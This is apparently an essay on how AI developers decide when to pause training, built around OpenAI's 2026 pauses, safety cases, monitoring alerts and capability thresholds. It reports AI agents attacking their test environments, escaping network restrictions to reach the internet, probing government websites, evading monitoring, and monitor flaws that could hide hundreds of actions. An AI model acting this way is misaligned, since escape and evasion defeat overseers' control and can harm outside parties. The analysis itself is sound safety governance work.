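On 18 August OpenAI said that it would keep its largest planned run on hold while it checked its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment. Two weeks later it disclosed that the run had restarted on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place. The hold lasted at least ten days, or more than five weeks if it began when OpenAI disclosed the breach.

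The published evidence of alignment was about Astra, but the large run was training a future version of it. OpenAI built a test based on the breach that gave a model a very hard task and the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of cases, while Astra never did.

That is a large improvement, but how much risk it rules out depends on the number of attempts. Zero attacks in 50 attempts, for example, would be consistent with a true attack rate of up to about 6%, by the calculation for clean records. Astra might also have recognised that it was being tested.

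A test modelled on the last failure may also miss the next one. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, quoted by Mowshowitz, warned against equating good safety work with whatever would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. He argued that better test environments and monitoring don't address the underlying problem of models that behave badly.

The large run restarted four days before OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, and the model went on sale two days after the designation. Formally crossing the company's highest cyber threshold therefore prompted no new halt. OpenAI had already taken precautions, and by September it judged them sufficient. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that Astra was better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring, which makes that judgement harder to check.

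On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, an agent in a training run found a gap in the network restrictions and reached the public internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case had assumed the model could not do this. The company stopped that run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was fixed and tested the system further.

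The September incident did far less damage than the July breach, as far as anyone has reported, yet OpenAI stopped more work in response and stated more clearly what would end the pause. By then it had reason to treat an escape as a warning of something worse, but it was also under other pressures again. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing its agents' unexpected behaviour on federal websites.

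Before training resumed on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This testing was better evidence for restarting than a checklist of new controls, because the agents were trying to defeat the controls. The public learned of the restart only on 23 October.

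A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had published the results of their tests of OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters reported that the testers had not verified the fixes.

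### Anthropic's different argument

Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. But on 14 August the company said that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. It said these safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. OpenAI announced its own pause four days later, and the two companies seemed to have taken opposite positions.

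Anthropic's response to its incidents was more like OpenAI's than it first appeared, because it had also stopped some training. On 1 September, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models after the incidents, and briefly stopped its own tests. It had also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and some were still on hold. However, Anthropic had decided against a general pause of its most capable models.

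Anyone comparing the two companies in mid-August would have misjudged Anthropic, because it had not yet disclosed these pauses. Mowshowitz points to another response that people rarely count as a pause. According to Anthropic's risk report, the company had to rewind part of the training of its model Mythos after an alignment mistake. Rewinding uses time and compute, much as a pause does, but a company can do it without announcing it publicly.

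Anthropic's argument depended on its safeguards working. A lack of catastrophic harm couldn't show that they did, because the models might not have been capable enough to cause it.

Good safeguards might keep working as models improve, but protection that comes from a model's limited ability will disappear as that ability grows. A developer that doesn't know which of the two is protecting it needs a trigger based on capability, because it can't tell from an absence of catastrophes when the protection has run out.

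### What caused the pause

OpenAI gave several reasons for its summer pause. In its statement of 18 August, the company cited the breach, the early evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its internal research. The same day, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). According to the newsletter The Deep View, Altman told TIME that no single incident had led to the decision, and that the company's most powerful models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" while advancing faster than expected.

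OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense on 18 August, and Mowshowitz understood it to be over. If it was, it began by 4 August, at least two days before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. In that case, the conclusion can't have started the pause, although early test results might have contributed. In September OpenAI described the pause as following the Hugging Face incident, and Condon dates the pause to July.

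The breach most likely led to the two-week pause, and Astra's test results to the restrictions on Astra. The hold on the largest run is harder to explain. OpenAI tied it to evidence of alignment, which suggests that Altman's concern played a part, but the company published no threshold for misalignment. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much misalignment would have kept the run on hold, or what lower level OpenAI considered acceptable by 28 August.

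The September pause is some evidence that an incident can trigger a pause without a new capability finding. That evidence is weakened because the events of that summer had already changed how OpenAI's leaders saw such incidents. No test result alone has led OpenAI to pause training across several models.

The pauses were also fairly cheap. Forlini cites estimates that OpenAI spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power to investigate the breach. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Astra still went on sale 27 days after OpenAI first said it might be Critical. A company's willingness to stop for a few weeks is poor evidence that it would stop for a year while a rival caught up.

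Pausing may also have been in OpenAI's own interest. The security researcher Joshua Saxe, quoted by Mowshowitz, argued that no company wants to train models that hack their own test environments and expose the company to legal liability. Mowshowitz agreed that self-interest played a large part, but still gave OpenAI credit for taking expensive measures. A trigger faces a harder test when the danger falls mostly on other people, such as when a model works well for its developer but could help someone build a biological weapon.

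Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a positive sign and a possible guide for other developers. According to Axios, she argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not delaying for a fixed period. The summer pause is hard to judge by that measure because OpenAI set the standards, decided when it had met them, and chose how much of the evidence to publish.

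OpenAI let outsiders investigate part of the case. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a six-day investigation at the company's offices into how the agents had behaved between 26 June and 13 July. OpenAI decided what to pause, and when to restart, after those dates.

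## Rules that use both kinds of indicator

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had a serious incident and a worrying test result within weeks of each other, and it decided case by case how much work to stop in response to each. A developer that writes its rules in advance has to decide how to combine the two kinds of evidence, starting with whether either one alone is enough to trigger a pause.

### One alarm or two

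Suppose a developer has two tests with independent errors, and each test catches 90% of dangerous models and gives a false alarm on 20% of safe ones. If either test can trigger a pause, the developer misses a dangerous model only when both tests miss it, which happens 10% × 10% = 1% of the time, so detection rises to 99%. But a safe model must pass both tests to avoid a pause, which happens 80% × 80% = 64% of the time, so false alarms rise to 36%. If a pause requires both tests to fire, detection falls to 90% × 90% = 81% and false alarms fall to 20% × 20% = 4%.

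With the values from the earlier expected-loss example, pausing on either alarm is better when the harm is 25 times as large as the loss from a pause. The expected loss is then 17.9, compared with 23.7 for requiring both alarms. Requiring both is better when the harm is only 2.5 times as large, with an expected loss of 6.6 compared with 17.0 for pausing on either.

Shared errors weaken both results. Suppose half of each test's errors come from a cause that affects both tests at once. The either-alarm rule then misses about 5% of dangers instead of 1%, and the both-alarms rule gives false alarms in about 11% of safe cases instead of 4%. If the tests always erred together, the second test would add nothing.

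Two capability tests can easily share errors, since poor elicitation or a model that recognises it is being tested would lower both scores. A test and an incident record should fail more independently because they come from different settings, but a single mistake can still affect both. This happened when OpenAI underestimated what the model behind the Hugging Face breach could do and therefore left it unmonitored.

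A rule that requires both a high score and an incident cannot trigger a pause before the incident, so it loses the early warning that the score could provide. If either one is enough, a company would have to halt over every disputed score. Most practical designs avoid this choice by tying different actions to different kinds of evidence.

### Cheap steps for early signals

A graded response uses minor, reversible steps for early signals and reserves a full pause for firm ones. Austin's staged pandemic restrictions worked this way. Weaker evidence can justify a less disruptive step. In the earlier example, a pause is worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds 4%, but a step that has a downside of 4 units and prevents half of the 1,000 units of harm is worth taking once the chance exceeds 4/500 = 0.8%.

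The High and Critical levels in OpenAI's framework are two grades of this kind, but the company's response to the breach was more finely graded. OpenAI first stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then decided workload by workload what could resume. It moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first, which makes sense because a pause is much less useful if safety researchers can't work during it.

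The company also tied its monitoring to capability. By 18 August, it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it extended this to every use of the model with tools.

Under a graded response, a developer might never reach the top grade. The less disruptive steps look like action, and a company under commercial pressure can keep adding them while it argues that the firm signal hasn't arrived. One remedy is to make these steps expire. For example, a developer that has delayed a release for 60 days would have to either show that its safeguards are adequate or move up a grade.

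### Measuring safeguards alongside capability

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes paired thresholds for two kinds of indicator. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, such as a model's performance on hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a proxy for how well safeguards work, which a capability score doesn't measure. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. If it can't, development is put on hold until it can.

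The pairs depend on a risk tolerance, which is the most risk that society will accept. Any two of the three quantities determine the third. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01 severe cyberattacks a year, or one a century, and that safeguards block some share of the attacks that a model would otherwise make possible. Then

share that safeguards must block = 1 − (tolerance / attacks per year without safeguards)

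| Severe attacks without safeguards | Share that safeguards must block |
|---|---|
| One every 20 years | 80% |
| One every five years | 95% |
| One every two years | 98% |

The calculation also works in reverse. If the developer can show only that its safeguards block 90% of attacks, it has to stop before the model could cause more than one severe attack a decade without those safeguards. Campos and colleagues think this direction is more realistic, because developers have few safeguards against the worst risks and can mainly control how capable their models become.

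Pairing also gives incidents a definite role. Suppose incidents show that real attackers get past the safeguards 20% of the time, not 10% as estimated. The permitted level of danger without safeguards then halves, to one attack every 20 years, and a model that was below the threshold may now be above it even though its test scores haven't changed. An incident can therefore put a model above the threshold by correcting the estimate of how well the safeguards work, without proving that the model is catastrophically dangerous.

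The rate of attacks without safeguards is difficult to estimate. Campos and colleagues suggest structured surveys in which experts might judge which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. Those tasks would become the test. This is a better basis for a threshold than "meaningful uplift", but it is still a forecast, and the experts could all be wrong in the same direction.

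Developers are far from having rules that use both kinds of indicator. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. OpenAI came close to a paired measurement in August, when it had evidence of Astra's hacking ability and a test of whether Astra would attack surrounding systems. But it never published what result Astra needed on that test to justify continuing.

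Before the final training run, while the model is still small, a developer can set the tolerance, agree the thresholds and predict which safeguards it will need, leaving mainly measurement for the end. Campos and colleagues present this as a way to lighten the burden on developers. It also means that people choose the thresholds before they know whether the model will cross them.

### A cheap test that forces a better one

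Good tests for dangerous capabilities are slow and expensive, and a developer may not have built them by the time it needs them. Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, addressed this in its 2024 *AGI Readiness Policy* by committing to run LiveCodeBench, an inexpensive public test of coding ability, on its models. Once a model scored above 50%, Magic had to have a full set of dangerous-capability tests, along with planned safeguards. If the tests weren't ready, it would halt further development until they were.

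This halt is triggered when a developer doesn't know whether its model is dangerous. A high coding score is decent evidence that the developer can no longer assume the model is harmless, though it is poor evidence that the model is dangerous. The developer can avoid the halt entirely by preparing early, so a false alarm wastes little more than some testing.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable, has a similar structure. A developer starts with low-cost evaluations and compares the results with a threshold for general capability and with others set below the level at which each hazard would arise. More extensive measures apply to models at the frontier.

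When only models that trigger a first test are given the full test, the first test should be easy to trigger, because the full test cannot catch a danger that the first one misses. Suppose the first test catches 99% of dangers but gives false alarms in half of safe cases, and the full test catches 90% of dangers with false alarms in 20% of safe cases. If a pause requires both tests to trigger, and their errors are independent, the sequence catches 89% of dangers with false alarms in 10% of safe cases. Compared with the full test alone, the sequence catches almost as many dangers with half the false alarms, and half the safe models never need the full test.

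The weak point of this design is the choice of inexpensive test. A model could become unusually good at biology without scoring higher on a coding test. A fixed threshold also goes out of date. For example, leading models passed 50% on LiveCodeBench long ago. The design is still useful for developers that are catching up, and for any new danger that lacks a good test.

### Making the developer show that training is safe

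The most demanding design halts work by default and lets it continue only when the developer has shown that continuing is safe. The usual way to show this is with a safety case, which safety-critical industries have long used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

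On 28 September, during its second pause of the year, OpenAI applied the idea to training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper proposes that a developer should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration because new abilities emerge at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

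The procedure, described by the Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, has several checks:

- The case has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring.
- A member of another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team must answer it.
- Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
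- If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause all the affected training.

The individual vetoes work like an either-alarm rule, with people in place of tests. If three reviewers each spotted 70% of bad cases and wrongly blocked 10% of good ones, and judged independently, together they would stop 97% of the bad cases and 27% of the good ones. But the reviewers read the same documents and work for the same company, so their errors will overlap a good deal. The dissent report should help more than another veto would, because its author has to look for evidence that the training team left out.

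Safety cases combine leading and lagging indicators. Stelling and colleagues note that they typically rest on three kinds of argument: that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. A high test score undermines the first, an escape undermines the second, and observed scheming undermines the third. Any of these can stop development without anyone having to show how close the company came to catastrophe.

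OpenAI stopped a run on 20 September because an agent's escape contradicted its safety case. In July, people had argued over whether a far worse event met the definition of Critical.

A written argument can still be wrong or self-serving, and at OpenAI the people who judge it answer to the company that wants to train the model. The guidelines give internal oversight bodies and auditors access to check the claims, but how much this helps will depend on whether a veto ever stops a training run that the company badly wants.

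### Successive limits

In November OpenAI proposed extending the reversed burden of proof to the whole industry. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on the limits.

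A common limit needs a common measure. A week earlier, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If *pᵢ* is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came *i*th, then over *N* tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

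A lower number means better prediction. At 0.7, the perplexity is e^0.7 ≈ 2, so on average the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models at that level to be harder to audit and more aware of being tested. He wants developers to agree on a first limit that none will cross until they can do something specific they can't do now, such as monitor models with a successor to reading their written reasoning. They would then set the next limit. This rule also pairs a capability measure with an oversight milestone.

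Perplexity has the advantage that a developer can measure it before anyone has built tests for the capabilities a model turns out to have. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thought perplexity was a much better basis for pacing than compute, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to set limits around.

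Perplexity is harder to compare between companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total of 91 on the logarithmic scale. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, they score 0.70 and 0.51, and only one appears to have crossed the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, but the companies would also have to agree on a passage that none of their models had seen in training.

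The more serious weakness is that perplexity reflects only the first stage of training. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's figures show little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all the progress in that period came from later training and from reasoning. A perplexity limit would not have been triggered in that time. A company that reached the limit could also keep improving its models in those other ways. Pachocki does propose combining perplexity with other measurements, which any workable limit would have to do.

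Nobody has shown how to infer a model's danger from its perplexity, even within one company's models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, remarked that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity. The perplexity limit, like the two-month time horizon, is therefore a number that people can measure but can't tie to a particular harm.

Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the November principles as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair for the principles alone, since the limits are "evolving" and the companies would presumably judge which safeguards are sufficient. Pachocki's version is more concrete, and it would become a real trigger if the companies replaced his window with a single number, defined the milestone and named someone other than themselves to check it.

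### A pause within the hour

OpenAI already runs a small trigger that has nearly all the features that the large ones lack. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. These examine what the model did with its tools and look for theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity.

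If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI's system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The new rule is a rule-out standard with a deadline. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to a cyber test and let the test continue, but something was in fact wrong. Under the new rule, tracing the alert would not have been enough, and staff would also have had to show that nothing was wrong.

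The company can use the strict standard because pausing one run for an afternoon is a small disruption compared with halting development. It can therefore tolerate many false alarms for each real one, though its staff may tolerate fewer. If the system monitored a million sessions a day and wrongly raised a top alert in one of every 100,000, staff would have to clear ten false alarms a day, and after a month they may start to clear them out of habit.

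The wording "expected to pause" also allows someone not to pause. In the September guidelines, OpenAI partly addressed this by having training pause automatically when nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

Automatic stops need testing too. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the mechanism for halting the model failed during the September escape. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes layers of protection from training to release. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. It also says that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, so nearly all of the response time is spent noticing the problem and deciding to act.

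### A set of triggers for cyberattacks

The table uses illustrative numbers to show how a developer might combine these designs. The reference harm is a severe cyberattack by criminals or by the model itself.

| Indicator | Threshold | Judge | Deadline | Action | Evidence needed to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated hacking tests during training | One eighth of the estimated danger level | Developer's safety team | 1 week after the test | Commission expert tests and build safeguards; training continues | None, as nothing stops |
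| Expert tests on hardened systems | Evaluators cannot rule out the Critical level | Outside evaluator | 2 days after first results | Delay release; stop work on the model outside the most secure environment | Safeguards withstand 300 varied attacks; evaluator accepts the safety case |
| Monitoring alerts | Staff cannot show that a serious alert is false | On-call teams | 30 minutes | Pause the activity | An explanation of the alert, and a tested fix if it was real |
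| Escapes | A model gets past a barrier that the safety case relies on | Head of security | Same day | Stop every run that shares the environment | Cause found; old logs searched; new attempts to escape fail |
| Break-ins | A model enters another organisation's systems without permission | Outside evaluator | 1 day after confirmation | Stop training and use of the model and its derivatives | Evidence that the model's behaviour has changed, as well as its environment |
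| Criminal use | Three times the usual monthly number of confirmed cases | Developer, with the national cyber agency | 1 week | Tighten access; delay stronger releases | Cases fall while the effort to find them stays the same |

A break-in meets the threshold regardless of how capable the model is. OpenAI's critics argued through July about the phrase "all severity levels", and a threshold worded this way would have settled that argument once OpenAI had confirmed its models' role. For expert tests, the deadline runs from the first results, because a firm verdict on Astra took another 25 days.

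Any row can trigger its action on its own, so false alarms add up. If each of the six rows gave a false alarm in 5% of quarters, independently of the others, there would be at least one false alarm in about 26% of quarters. This rate is acceptable only because most of the actions stop short of a general halt.

An outside evaluator judges the two rows with the most serious consequences for the developer. Few companies have even an independent internal reviewer. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and that the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. Governments often depend on what companies choose to tell them. When OpenAI delayed Astra in August, a White House official said the company had informed the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing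 cyber capabilities* (2026).

Publishing a table like this could give it some legal force. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The risk of a fine also gives cautious developers a reason to replace "will stop" with "may consider stopping". Regulators could remove that incentive by setting minimum triggers themselves.

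### What should end a pause

A short period without incidents is weak evidence about the risk of rare ones, by the 3/*n* bound. It is even weaker evidence during a pause, because the developer has stopped much of the work that could have gone wrong. A company that has paused after an incident will still be tempted to resume once some time has passed without another.

Suppose escapes happen about once every 90 days at normal levels of activity. A developer that fixed nothing would still have an 86% chance of going two weeks without an escape at normal activity, and a 98% chance if a pause cut activity to a tenth. Someone who thought a fix had a 50% chance of having worked should raise that to only about 54% after two weeks without an escape at normal activity, and hardly at all after two weeks without one during the pause.

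A deliberate attack on the repaired system is much more informative. If a broken system would survive the attack only 10% of the time and a repaired one would always survive, then survival raises the probability that the repair worked from the same 50% to 91%. OpenAI did something like this before restarting in October by having teams of agents try to break out.

After a capability trigger, the passage of time is not evidence that resuming is safe, because a model that could break into hardened systems in August can still do so in October. The developer can justify resuming only by showing that its safeguards are now sufficient for that capability.

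The new evidence should also cover more than the last failure. Within weeks of OpenAI's August restart, an agent got out through a different gap. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that the company then stopped for the second time in three months. OpenAI was evidently satisfied with its safeguards when it restarted, but they turned out to be inadequate.

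### Whether to wait for a trigger at all

Under all of these designs, work continues until a trigger fires. The AI Futures Project instead wants a pause as soon as possible. Its forecasters think the chance of catastrophe is far higher than the 4% that would justify a pause in the earlier example. If they are right, a trigger would only delay the pause, and it might fail to fire.

The best argument for pausing later is that a pause uses up a limited lead over rivals, and safety researchers may learn more from pausing once models are stronger. But this depends on people recognising the right moment, and the warnings OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face breach give little reason to be confident that they will.

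Amodei wants progress to slow, partly through a compulsory waiting period between model generations, but opposes a general pause. His approach requires less foresight than a trigger because the wait applies to every frontier model, dangerous or not. It also offers less protection if the danger is real, since a fixed wait ends on schedule regardless of the evidence. Triggers could address this by extending the wait when a test result or an incident justifies it.

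David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to protect themselves from competition. The worry is reasonable for some of the designs here. A large company can afford outside evaluators and long safety cases more easily than a start-up can, and companies that agree with each other to stop at a limit might also preserve their lead over everyone below it. But a limit on capability restricts the most capable developer first, and its rivals can keep catching up until they reach it too. Regulators could reduce costs for small developers by requiring only a cheap first test until a model approaches the frontier.

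Voluntary pauses also raise suspicion about motives. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that in September Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival companies. Siddiqui also reports that heavy use of Astra had by then left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position gives up less by slowing down. If OpenAI had published its trigger for a pause beforehand, outsiders could at least have checked whether the evidence met it.
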